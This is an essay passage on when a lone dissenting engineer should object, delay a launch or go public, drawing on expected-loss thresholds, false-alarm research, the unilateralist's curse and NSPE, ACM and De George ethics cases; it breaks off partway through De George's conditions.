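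The study is even less informative about a lone engineer. Its definition excludes warnings that the authorities rejected, and they usually reject minority safety judgments. By the time a regulator bans or labels something, many experts normally agree that it might be dangerous. Regulators also deal mostly with substances that reach millions of people, so scientists have far more data on them than on one launch or one submersible.

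In the swine flu case, the majority raised the false alarm. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly Spanish flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. One member of an advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never really discussed this. The flu never came back. About 40 million people had the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of 107 reports of a rare neurological disease, including six deaths.

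The man who wanted to store the vaccine was also in the minority about the risk, but he was less alarmed than his colleagues. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong, given what scientists believed about flu epidemics at the time. But discussing his suggestion would have taken little effort, and they conclude that decision-makers should hear disagreement before they commit themselves.

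### Clarke and Eddy's method for spotting a Cassandra

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former US national security official, and R.P. Eddy tried to find out which lone warners deserve attention. They call experts who predict a disaster but fail to convince the people in charge "Cassandras", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

The method has four parts, which Clarke and Eddy combine into a "Cassandra Coefficient". As Mal Warwick on Books describes them, they concern the threat, the person giving the warning, the critics and the decision-makers. Each part has a list of signs. It counts in favour of a warning if:

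- nothing like the disaster has happened before, so people find it hard to imagine;
- the warner is a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions received opinion and feels personally responsible;
- the critics have a professional stake in being right, or say that now is not the time;
- responsibility is so widely spread that no decision-maker has to act.

Several of these questions are sensible. For example, if nobody at a company is responsible for a hazard, the company's silence about it means very little. The list also helps explain why good warnings fail, which was Clarke's starting point in an interview with Big Think.

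According to Shelf Awareness's review of *Warnings* (2017), the book's seven historical cases all featured "accurate visions of looming disasters". Clarke and Eddy developed their system by searching history for past Cassandras, according to Big Think. Their signs therefore have the same weakness as a checklist drawn from Challenger, Fukushima and Titan, because there are no false alarms to compare them with.

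Weldon, Pollard and Camarda would all do well on the part of the test about the person giving the warning. They were experienced specialists with detailed objections, and two of them, by their own accounts, lost or gave up their jobs over a safety dispute. Their critics had money or reputation at stake. Under the test, all three would have deserved to be taken seriously, which may well have been right, but the test would not have distinguished them from Boisjoly, whose warning, unlike theirs, was borne out.

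The *Book review* on the Bayesian Investor blog tries the method on other warnings. The reviewer, who picks investments for a living, says that thousands of people as competent as the book's banking Cassandra warn about particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because the prescient warnings look so much like the mistaken ones. His scores would have given fairly low priority to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, the investment manager who ran a huge fraud, even though those warnings were correct and appear in the book. He also began to apply the criteria to four more subjects, including the danger of dihydrogen monoxide (a joke name for water), and expected to answer each with "a firm 'maybe'".

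This is one sceptical reader's attempt to score the cases, and he concedes that Clarke and Eddy might score them differently. But if two careful people can disagree when they apply it to the same warning, the test can't do much to settle a dispute between an engineer and her colleagues.

Clarke is more confident in *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article about the book, saying that governments are failing to act on the advice of experts "who are very likely to be right". Clarke proposes a small staff drawn from every cabinet agency to look for such warnings. Even if only one ignored expert in 50 were right, a few officials who read warnings and ordered cheap checks could easily be worth their salaries.

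### How often are dissenters right?

Nobody knows how often dissenters are right, and the available cases don't support even a rough estimate. An estimate would require a list of every occasion on which an engineer disagreed with her colleagues about a danger, including disagreements that were dropped after a brief conversation. The formal dissents filed at the NRC are the closest to such a list, but most disagreements at work never become formal.

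The cases people remember are a very biased sample of minority warnings. Suppose engineers give 100 such warnings, of which 20 are right. Disasters and inquiries make 15 of those 20 famous, while only two of the 80 mistaken warnings get any attention. Dissenters are then right in 15 of the 17 famous cases, or 88%, even though only 20% of all the warnings were right. These numbers are invented, but the famous cases could show the same 88% if 5% or 50% of all warnings were right, depending on how many correct and mistaken ones are forgotten.

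People inside an organisation can have the opposite bias. A manager who has heard 30 warnings in her career and seen no disasters may conclude that warnings are always wrong. She has probably forgotten that her teams fixed some of the faults and that others had only a 2% chance of causing trouble.

A dissenter's estimate of a risk can also be right when nothing goes wrong. Suppose she gives each of many systems a 10% chance of failing, and her estimates are accurate. A company that counts every uneventful launch as her mistake will conclude that she is right only about 10% of the time. It should instead check whether about a tenth of the systems that dissenters rate at 10% fail.

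A large organisation that keeps records could test whether its dissenters' estimates are right. Suppose it collects 25 cases in which one engineer put the chance of failure at 10%, the rest put it at 1%, and the system went ahead unchanged. The chance of at least one failure among the 25 is 93% if the dissenters are right and 22% if the majority is. With 100 cases, the expected number of failures is ten on the dissenters' estimate and one on the majority's, so the results would probably leave little doubt about which was closer.

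The records would need to show each person's estimate before the outcome, whether anybody changed the design because of the warning, and what inspectors found afterwards. If the records left out design changes, the company would count its successful repairs as false alarms. The inspection findings would let it learn from worn parts and near misses, which are much more common than disasters.

Few engineers work anywhere that has such records. The engineer in the invented example shouldn't raise her estimate just because Boisjoly was right, and her colleagues shouldn't lower theirs just because the feared accident at Indian Point never happened. They have to go back to the test data and to how each of them reached an estimate.

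## When an estimate justifies acting, and acting alone

The engineer in the invented example has a pooled estimate of 1.9% or 1.3%, depending on how she averages. She can't decide whether to act from either figure alone, because the decision also depends on how bad a failure would be, what downsides her step would have and how likely it is to help.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of failure, L the loss if the system fails, C the cost of a step, and r the chance that the step averts a failure that would otherwise happen. If she does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If she takes the step, the expected loss falls by rpL, but somebody has to pay C. The step is worth taking if:

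- rpL > C

Dividing both sides by rL gives the action threshold:

- p > C ÷ (rL)

C and L should include the harm to everyone affected, and they have to be in the same units. In the example the unit is one delay, so a delay counts as 1 and a failure counts as 120.

The example originally assumed that a delay would certainly prevent the failure. In that case r is 1 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 120, or 0.83%. Even her colleagues' estimate of 1% is above that, so all ten engineers should want the delay, and resolving the tenfold difference between their estimates would not change that.

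Suppose instead, more realistically, that a delay gives the team only a 50% chance of finding the fault. The threshold doubles:

- 1 ÷ (0.5 × 120) = 1.7%

Now her estimate matters, because the 1.9% she gets by averaging the probabilities is above the threshold, but the 1.3% she gets by averaging the log-odds is not. If her colleagues' errors are correlated enough that the nine count as 1.8 people, both averages are above it.

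When an estimate is close to the threshold, the choice between two formulas can decide whether to delay a launch, but delaying and launching have similar expected losses. If we count the loss from a delay as 1, a delay at an estimate of 1.9% prevents an expected loss of 1.14, so delaying is better by 0.14. At 1.3%, delaying is worse by a little over 0.2.

The bigger mistakes come from not knowing whose original estimate is right. If the true figure is 10%, going ahead without a delay gives up a gain of 5. If it is 1%, delaying wastes 0.4. For someone who gives the dissenter's figure a one-in-ten chance of being right, a test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.36 of a delay. So the engineers would do better to look for such a test than to argue about how to average the estimates.

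### Cheap steps

Suppose the engineer writes an objection that asks for a particular check. Writing it and running the check cost a hundredth of a delay. If the system is going to fail, there is a 5% chance that her objection leads someone to find the fault in time. The threshold is:

- 0.01 ÷ (0.05 × 120) = 0.17%

Her colleagues' 1% is six times that, so they should want her to write the objection even though they think she is wrong. The table compares writing the objection with the two kinds of delay and with going public, using invented figures for the cost and the chance of success.

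| Step | Cost, in delays | Chance of averting a failure | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection that asks for a check | 0.01 | 5% | 0.17% |
| Delay that always works | 1 | 100% | 0.83% |
| Delay that works half the time | 1 | 50% | 1.7% |
| Going public | 3 | 20% | 12.5% |

Cheap steps often need no agreement about the risk. A dissenter who tries to persuade nine people that the chance of failure is 10% will probably fail, but she may only need to persuade them that it is above 0.17%, which they already believe. Even her original 10%, on the other hand, wouldn't justify going public on these figures. (Some duties may apply whatever the calculation says.)

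The objection has such a low expected cost because the team delays the launch only if the check finds a problem. Suppose instead that the objection had a 10% chance of making nervous managers order a delay without checking anything, and that such a delay prevented failure half the time. The objection would still avert 5% of failures, but its expected cost would be 0.11. Its threshold would be 1.8%, slightly higher than the threshold for the delay itself. So she should name the check she wants and say what result would satisfy her.

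### What false alarms cost

With thresholds this low, most precautions will look unnecessary afterwards. If a company delays systems that each have a 1.7% chance of failure, about 59 of every 60 would have worked anyway. People may then stop listening. After an evacuation siren repeatedly went off by mistake in the town of Carnation, one resident told Nautilus that next time she would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

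Tornado warnings provide some of the best data on this problem. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters count a warning as false if they can't confirm a tornado at the predicted place and time, so the figure includes warnings of real risks that didn't materialise.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the country with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

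Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by issuing fewer warnings to avoid false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, and Simmons saw merit in fewer false alarms.

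Lim and colleagues analyzed four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. Neither a county's false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people took protective action. People didn't know the local rate, and they generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

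Lim and colleagues relied on people's accounts of what they had done, which may be wrong. Simmons and Sutter used data on actual deaths and injuries, but areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways their analysis missed. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning false alarms at random.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an online experiment in Britain. In each of ten rounds, people received a forecast and said how much of a 500-point budget they would spend on protection against an extreme season. The researchers designed some forecasts to give false alarms about 47% of the time, compared with 14% for accurate forecasts. People who had received many false alarms were willing to spend less on protection when a warning came. People whose forecasts had often missed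 extreme seasons were willing to spend more, whether or not there was a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the probability stated in the forecast.

False alarms therefore seem to reduce trust in the person who raised them, but not so much that she should expect everyone to ignore her. The experiment also suggests that a dissenter should state a probability. If the system works, her colleagues have good reason to trust her less if she wrote "this will fail", but little reason if she wrote "about 2%".

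She can include lost credibility in C. Suppose she expects to object to ten more systems, each with a 1.9% chance of failure, and each objection has a 5% chance of averting a failure. Those future objections are worth 10 × 0.05 × 120 × 1.9%, or 1.14 delays. If an unfounded objection now made each of them 1% less likely to succeed, it would add about 0.011 to C and raise the threshold for objecting from 0.17% to about 0.36%. If it made them 20% less likely to succeed, the threshold would be about 4%, and she should save her objection for a more dangerous system. The size of this effect in engineering teams is uncertain. It is probably smaller when she gives reasons, because colleagues can check them, whereas people can judge a siren only by its record.

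### What silence costs

Staying silent about a concern is also risky, and organisations find that risk harder to notice. A false alarm leaves a record because it delays a launch and annoys a manager. If an engineer says nothing and the system works, nobody learns that her silence put others at risk.

Research on alerts in Ukraine gives some idea of how much harm warnings can prevent. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied more than 3,000 smartphone alerts about military attacks. Another version of the research, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that people avoided 35% to 45% of civilian casualties by responding to the alerts. It also estimates that people responded less quickly as the war went on, and that they could have avoided another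 8% to 15% of casualties in the later periods if they had kept responding as they had at first.

This decline doesn't seem to be simply a reaction to false alarms. The researchers found that changes in the quality of the alerts couldn't explain it, and that people responded least after living under a long state of emergency. Accurate warnings can also wear people out, so colleagues may respond less to an engineer who raises every concern with the same urgency, even if she is always right.

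These percentages come from warnings to whole populations about bombs, so they won't carry over to an engineering team. But she can use the same formula to estimate the expected loss from staying silent in her own case. At 1.9%, the expected loss from not writing the objection is 0.05 × 120 × 1.9%, or 0.114 of a delay, about 11 times the loss from writing it. At her colleagues' 1%, it is six times the loss from writing it. So avoiding embarrassment doesn't justify staying silent unless the damage to her credibility is large.

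### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If L is large enough, the formula justifies almost anything. Suppose someone claims that a system could cause a loss a billion times as bad as a delay. If a delay works half the time, the threshold is one in 500 million. Hardly anyone could prove that the true probability is below that, so anyone who can imagine a terrible enough disaster could always demand a delay. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance he means it seems to justify paying.

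Such arguments often work equally well in the other direction. The delayed system might have prevented a catastrophe, and if the chance of that is also about one in 500 million, the two possibilities cancel out. The decision depends on the difference between the two chances, which nobody can estimate. An estimate of 1.9% avoids this problem, because remote speculations about the dangers of a delay are far too unlikely to offset it.

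People also make calculation errors much more often than once in 500 million attempts. This is a problem for those who argue that a system is safe, too. Suppose a safety analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is worthless, and systems with worthless analyses fail 1% of the time. The chance of disaster is then at least one in 100,000, however small the calculated risk.

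Ignoring any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, lets small risks add up. A company could launch a thousand systems, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of disaster, and ignore the risk every time, even though its overall risk would be about one in 1,100.

Whether a small probability should count depends on where it came from. If it comes from failure records or a known mechanism, and a good test result would lower it, it belongs in the expected-loss calculation even if it is very small. If the only argument for it is that nobody can rule the failure out, no test could lower it, and multiplying it by an enormous loss doesn't make it better evidence. Most real disputes fall between these cases. In those disputes, large stakes are a strong reason to investigate further and a weaker reason to do something drastic based on a guess.

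Ordinary reviews may not deal with such risks either. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics raised the small chance of a devastating escape, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Armstrong thinks these methods were designed for ordinary research hazards, and that nobody had reason to expect them to work for a very rare catastrophe. With so little data, conclusions depend heavily on the model each person uses, and competent people reach very different ones.

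### The unilateralist's curse

Some steps don't need anyone else's agreement. If the engineer posts the test data online, it is public whether or not her nine colleagues approve, and any of them could have done the same. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that people in this position will act too often, even if they all want what is best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

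In their model, each of N people can take some action alone. The action has a true value, V*, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate of it is V* plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is above zero. Suppose V* is negative, so that nobody should act. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that any one person wrongly acts is:

- q = 1 − F(−V*)

The chance that at least one of them does is:

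- 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a disclosure worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty people, it is about 64%.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, since people are as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. The average of their estimates might be accurate, but whether the action is taken depends on the highest one, which tends to be further above the truth the more people there are. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

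Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Joseph Rotblat's case is less clear. Rotblat, a physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb. He decided to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out and helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb.

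The 40% figure assumes that people's errors are unrelated. If all ten always made the same errors, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be only 5%. So when colleagues rely on the same sources, their agreement is weaker evidence, but the curse is weaker too.

The same problem occurs when any one person can block something. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a resolution. The committee in Pritchard's nuclear case is another example because it had never acted without unanimity. If it treats any No as a veto, and each of the seven members has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing a sound proposal, it will reject about 30% of sound proposals. That is a reason for Alison to ask for the missing calculation before she votes No.

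Whether the unilateralist's curse applies to a dissenter depends on what she does. A written objection leaves the decision to other people, so if she is wrong, it does little harm unless they make the same mistake. But if she can halt the launch herself, or publish data that can't be made secret again, her mistake can do harm even if nobody else shares it.

### Sharing, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough that the group no longer acts or blocks too often. The principle still allows them to act or block alone. In the example of the ten people, each would have to reduce her chance of a mistaken disclosure from 5% to about 0.5% to bring the group's chance back to 5%.

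The simplest remedy is to share all the evidence and reasoning, so that the group can form a single estimate and no one acts alone on a mistaken one. But people may not know who else is in the same position, and they may still disagree after hearing everything. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the action in dispute, as with a dangerous discovery about a virus.

People can also correct their own estimates. A sensible bidder bids less than she thinks an item is worth, because she knows that if she wins, everyone else thought it was worth less. Similarly, someone thinking of acting alone should ask what the action would be worth if hers were the most favourable estimate in the group. Bostrom and colleagues work out the correction for a case in which the values of possible actions average zero, and both those values and people's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person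 can act, she should do so if her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

Few people could do this calculation for a real decision. So Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. If it can't hold a vote, each person could try to predict the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety, and a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

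Voting is very effective against mistaken disclosures. If each of the ten people has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least six of them will be wrong only about three times in a million. But a vote can also block disclosures that ought to happen. Suppose a disclosure is worthwhile, but the evidence is hard to read and each person has only a 30% chance of recognising that the disclosure is worthwhile. It will happen 97% of the time if anyone can act alone, but only 5% of the time if it needs six votes. When most people are likely to overlook a danger, requiring a vote may do more harm than the curse.

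### Would conformity have been better?

Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They admit it isn't clear that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought nobody should leak them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet.

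"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives several replies to the objection that some mavericks did good by acting alone. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did harm. In Daniel Ellsberg's case, the vote on leaking the Pentagon Papers could include people who had no access to them, such as the American public. And people may have been so deferential in the past that the curse, by making them more likely to act alone, brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

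*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds that people today should still adopt the principle if past independent action turned out well because of luck. But if it turned out well because it offset too much deference, and people are still too deferential, adopting the principle could make things worse. The draft also warns that conformity can help the wrong groups, since the bosses of a criminal cartel would find it easier to stay together if none would break ranks without the others' approval.

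*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that people are still too deferential. It lists pressures that already discourage people from acting alone, including conformity, loyalty to friends, lawsuits and lost promotions, and concludes that a general rule against acting alone would only add to these pressures. It recommends arguing instead about the specific harm an action might do.

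Its historical examples, such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, have the same selection problem as a list of famous correct warnings. In most of them, the people in power also had different values, whereas the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. But the point about existing pressures applies well to engineers, who can lose their jobs for objecting, as Lochridge did. If an engineer who faces that risk also learns to distrust her judgment because she is alone, she may stay silent when she should speak. The curse is a better argument against taking irreversible steps than against objecting.

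Armstrong accepts the model but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. He describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though many others are running similar searches and the curse could apply, because many later stages of development exist to find side effects. In his view, people need to worry about the curse mainly in cases of rare catastrophes, weak regulation or new technology, where such protections are missing.

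The same reasoning applies to a warning. If the engineer reports her concern to a competent regulator, she is like the researcher who passes on the molecule, because people who know more can still reject it. If she publishes instructions for exploiting the fault, it is too late for anyone to overrule her. She does have to make sure that the regulator will review her report. OSHA never began to investigate Lochridge's complaint, so no one was there to correct a mistake or act on a correct warning.

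### When nobody else has acted

The curse is also much weaker if people take one another's inaction into account. Suppose any of ten people can publish a finding that is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, and each has a private hint that is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable hint publishes, a harmful finding comes out 94% of the time.

But her decision matters only if none of the other nine publishes. If they all publish whenever their hints are favourable, and none has, then all nine must have had unfavourable hints. Her single favourable hint can't outweigh those, so she should stay silent.

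If everyone reasons this way, though, nobody publishes, and their silence is no longer evidence about their hints. She would then have reason to publish. The stable solution is for each person with a favourable hint to publish only some of the time, about 22% with these numbers. A harmful finding is then published 43% of the time instead of 94%, and a helpful one is still published 83% of the time.

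People are unlikely to decide at random whether to publish, but because real evidence varies in strength, they can get a similar result by acting only when theirs is unusually strong. Discussion still works better when it is possible, because the group can then use all of its members' evidence.

Colleagues may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the evidence. They may fear losing their jobs, or may never have looked at the file. Their inaction is then weak evidence about the danger, and a dissenter who counts each colleague's silence as a contrary judgment will be too reluctant to act.

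The engineer in the example should also avoid correcting for her colleagues' disagreement twice. She has already lowered her estimate from 10% to 1.9% because of what the other nine think. If those nine are the only other people who could act, that reduction already accounts for her being the outlier, and she shouldn't lower the estimate again because of the curse. She needs a further correction only if there are others whose views she hasn't considered, such as engineers at a supplier who have the same data and have also kept quiet.

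### Is the launch the unilateral act?

The unilateralist's curse can apply to launching something as well as to stopping it, though people usually bring it up to discourage the person who wants to stop something. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic one goes ahead and changes the climate for everyone. Armstrong makes a similar point about large technology companies, which can release a product to huge numbers of people at once. He thinks a company in this position shouldn't rely on its own first judgment, though it may still be right to go ahead.

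Whether someone is acting alone depends on who counts as part of the group. Lochridge seemed to be the obstacle inside OceanGate, but his view was common in the wider submersible industry, where the company was the outlier. OceanGate acted unilaterally by diving in an uncertified vessel, and Lochridge was trying to bring the company back into line with other experts.

The engineer in the example could be an outlier among her colleagues while her company is an outlier in its industry. Suppose ten companies could each launch a similar dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Then there is a 40% chance that at least one of them launches. If hers is the only company that wants to go ahead, the nine colleagues who disagree with her may all belong to the most mistaken group in the industry.

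Bostrom and colleagues notice a related problem with voting. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who did would leave out many of its critics. The same can happen inside a company if engineers who thought a system too dangerous refused to work on it.

This isn't a reason for her to assume that her company is wrong. Other companies may have stayed out because they lacked money or customers, in which case their absence isn't evidence about safety, so it is useful to ask why they stayed out. If several competent teams studied the same design and rejected it as unsafe, she should count their judgments alongside those of her nine colleagues.

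A delay at her own company also prevents less harm if the danger is to the public and a rival would launch an equally dangerous system anyway. Suppose a rival would do so half the time. A delay that would otherwise have worked half the time then works only a quarter of the time, and its threshold rises to 1 ÷ (0.25 × 120), or 3.3%. Her estimate of 1.9% is no longer enough to justify a delay by her company alone. But a warning that reaches all the companies, through a regulator or an industry body, might still be worthwhile, because it could stop the rival as well.

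## What professional ethics asks of an overruled engineer

An engineer may have duties that a calculation of expected losses leaves out, because professional codes have rules for members whose warnings go unheeded. For example, the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States requires engineers whose judgment "is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". The society's Board of Ethical Review applies the code to particular cases and publishes them without real names.

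### Whether being outvoted counts

The rule plainly covers an engineer whose manager rejects her safety advice to save money. It is less clear whether the rule covers the engineer in the invented example, whose nine colleagues know the same system and think she is wrong.

An earlier version of the code, which NSPE prints beneath one of its oldest cases, required engineers to point out the consequences if a "non-technical authority" overruled them. That sentence wouldn't have applied to the dissenting engineer, because her nine colleagues are also engineers, although another sentence required engineers to report any dangerous conditions they observed. The current rule doesn't mention non-technical authority, so it can cover her if someone with authority sides with her colleagues. She has been overruled if the ten vote on the launch and she loses, or if a manager approves it because the other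 nine are satisfied, but not if her colleagues only tell her that she worries too much.

The other half of the condition, that the circumstances endanger life or property, is harder to apply because the ten engineers disagree about whether they do. If the nine are right, she has nothing to report. She can only go by her own assessment of the danger, and a mistaken engineer would do the same. This risk of error is tolerable because the rule only requires her to notify people, who can then judge for themselves.

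### Refusing to build an unsafe machine

Case 65-12, from 1965, comes close to a dispute between competent engineers. As NSPE describes it, Company A designed some factory machinery and gave the plans to Company B, which was to build it. B's engineers believed they had found miscalculations and thought the machine might endanger the lives of people near it. Company A replied that its own engineers considered the design adequate and safe, and B's managers told their engineers to proceed.

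The Board decided that B's engineers had been right to report their concerns, but that they should do more. It thought an impartial group of experts, such as a technical society, should review the design, since there seemed to be an honest difference of opinion. It also said the engineers should refuse to work on the machine until they were satisfied it was safe, even if they lost their jobs. The code at the time told engineers not to complete, sign or seal unsafe plans, and nobody had asked B's engineers to do any of these. The Board thought it too narrow to apply the code only to those acts, and held that engineers shouldn't take part in dangerous work in any way.

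Unlike a lone dissenter, B's engineers had the advantage of agreeing with each other. But the ruling depends on what they believed, not how many of them believed it, so one engineer could presumably refuse on the same grounds. She could refuse even after the impartial experts had found the design safe, if she still wasn't satisfied. However, such a finding is strong evidence and ought to make her less worried. Her duty to refuse lasts only as long as she holds her opinion, so she has to keep reviewing it as new evidence comes in.

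The Board also didn't say how probable a failure has to be before a machine counts as unsafe, so the engineer still needs a threshold for when to act.

The ruling may carry less weight today. According to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, and the code sections this one relied on no longer exist. When the Board summarised the ruling in Case 82-5, it described the engineers as "ethically justified" in refusing, which sounds more like a permission than a duty.

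The effect of refusing also depends on the engineer's job. If B's engineers withdraw, the company can look for others. In Case 92-4, which the Online Ethics Center summarises, a government engineer had to decide whether to issue a permit. The Board thought it would be wrong for him to withdraw and that he should refuse the permit. This makes sense if a more compliant colleague would otherwise issue it. But his refusal is a veto, so the unilateralist's curse can apply to it. An engineer with that power should be more confident that she is right than one who only declines to do the work.

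### A doubt about somebody else's product

The NSPE board's Case 08-10 concerned an engineer at MedTech, a medical equipment maker. A colleague asked him to look at an infant respirator. He wasn't an expert on respirators, but he thought a relief valve might be in the wrong place, which could sometimes expose a baby's lungs to dangerously high pressure. Nobody had reported an incident, and fixing the fault would have stopped production for part of a week.

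The engineer told the manager responsible, who wasn't an engineer. A month later the engineer learned that nothing had changed and that hundreds of new respirators were on the market. The manager told him a design team was still looking into it. He replied that he would have to report the matter to a federal regulator without prompt action.

The Board thought it was unethical of him to say this. He had no part in designing the respirator and no special expertise in it, so he might not have had all the information he needed, and people who presumably knew more were investigating. He should first have found out what they were doing. If they were doing nothing meaningful, he should have tried other channels inside the company before considering going outside it.

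The Board only presumed that the design team was competent, and it set no time limit, so the team could have gone on looking into the valve for a year while babies used the respirators. But its first step was a good one. The design team might have needed only an hour to explain why the valve was where it was, and if they couldn't, the engineer's case to management would have been much stronger. He could also have asked when they expected to finish.

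The NSPE Board expected more persistence from a young software engineer at a hospital, who objected when a group connecting new software to intensive-care monitors considered cutting back on testing because it was behind schedule. The Board told him to press his concerns up to the body that runs the hospital, and said he might then have to report them outside the hospital. Unlike the group, he was an expert in software, whereas the MedTech engineer probably knew less than the people he disagreed with. The Board's rulings fit the idea that a dissenter should defer more to people who know more than she does, though the Board didn't use the term "epistemic peer".

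It also matters whether there is a standard to judge the danger against. The Board contrasted the MedTech engineer with Engineer Doe, whom a company had hired to study its waste discharge. Doe found that the discharge would violate the official water-quality standard. The company ended his contract, told him not to write a report, and then presented data at a public hearing to show that it met the standard. The Board held that Doe had to tell the authority what he had found.

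A dissenter often has no such standard to point to. In another case, a new consumer product had passed its maker's usual safety tests, but an engineer noticed that it performed inconsistently and asked for more tests. No standards existed for such a product, and the NSPE Board did not consider the company's refusal unreasonable. It held that the engineer, after resigning, could testify at a public hearing on safety standards as long as he was competent and truthful and kept the company's confidences. The Board's position seems hard on him, because standard tests are most likely to miss something when the product is new.

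### Honest differences of opinion

The NSPE board accepts that engineers can disagree on a technical question without either side behaving badly. In Case 63-6, it pointed out that equally qualified engineers who agree on all the physical facts, such as water flow and soil conditions, can still reach different conclusions.

In Case 79-2, the NSPE board considered a dispute over a landfill. Two engineers had designed a hill of waste more than 100 feet higher than the original proposal. Another engineer, who lived in the town, argued in public that methane would seep into neighbouring property and pollute the groundwater. The board thought he was right to raise his concern. It also held that if the authorities considered his views and went ahead anyway, everyone should accept that each engineer had acted within the code. This didn't require him to agree that the landfill was safe.

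The NSPE board has been much stricter about attacks on people's integrity. When a company's director of engineering accused an expert witness of bias without offering any support, the board judged the accusation unethical, though it added that disagreeing with conventional wisdom isn't unethical in itself. In another case, the board approved of engineers petitioning against a court's decision to seal the records of a bridge collapse, but not of their calling the decision "a brazen violation of engineering ethics". So the dissenter may say that her colleagues have underestimated a failure rate, but if she accuses them of covering up for management, she needs evidence of that too.

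### The computing code

The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) fits a minority judgment better. It requires computing professionals to report any signs of risks in a system that might lead to harm, even if nobody has overruled them. A programmer whose whole team thinks the software is safe therefore still has to report what worries her. If leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The bar for reporting is lower than in an earlier ACM code, which asked for reports only of dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage".

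The current code also cautions that "capricious or misguided" reports can do harm, and that professionals should assess the situation carefully before reporting. Most of the programmer's colleagues will probably think "misguided" describes her, so the word works better as a test of how she reached her view than of whether she is right. If she has checked her result and asked her colleagues for their reasons, she may still raise a false alarm, but she hasn't been careless.

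### De George's impartial observer

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a well-known set of conditions for going public, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. As a rule of thumb, De George thinks employees of a large company may go public about the safety of a product if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
- they have told their superiors;
- having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.

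They are obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

- they have documented evidence that "would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company's policy is wrong;
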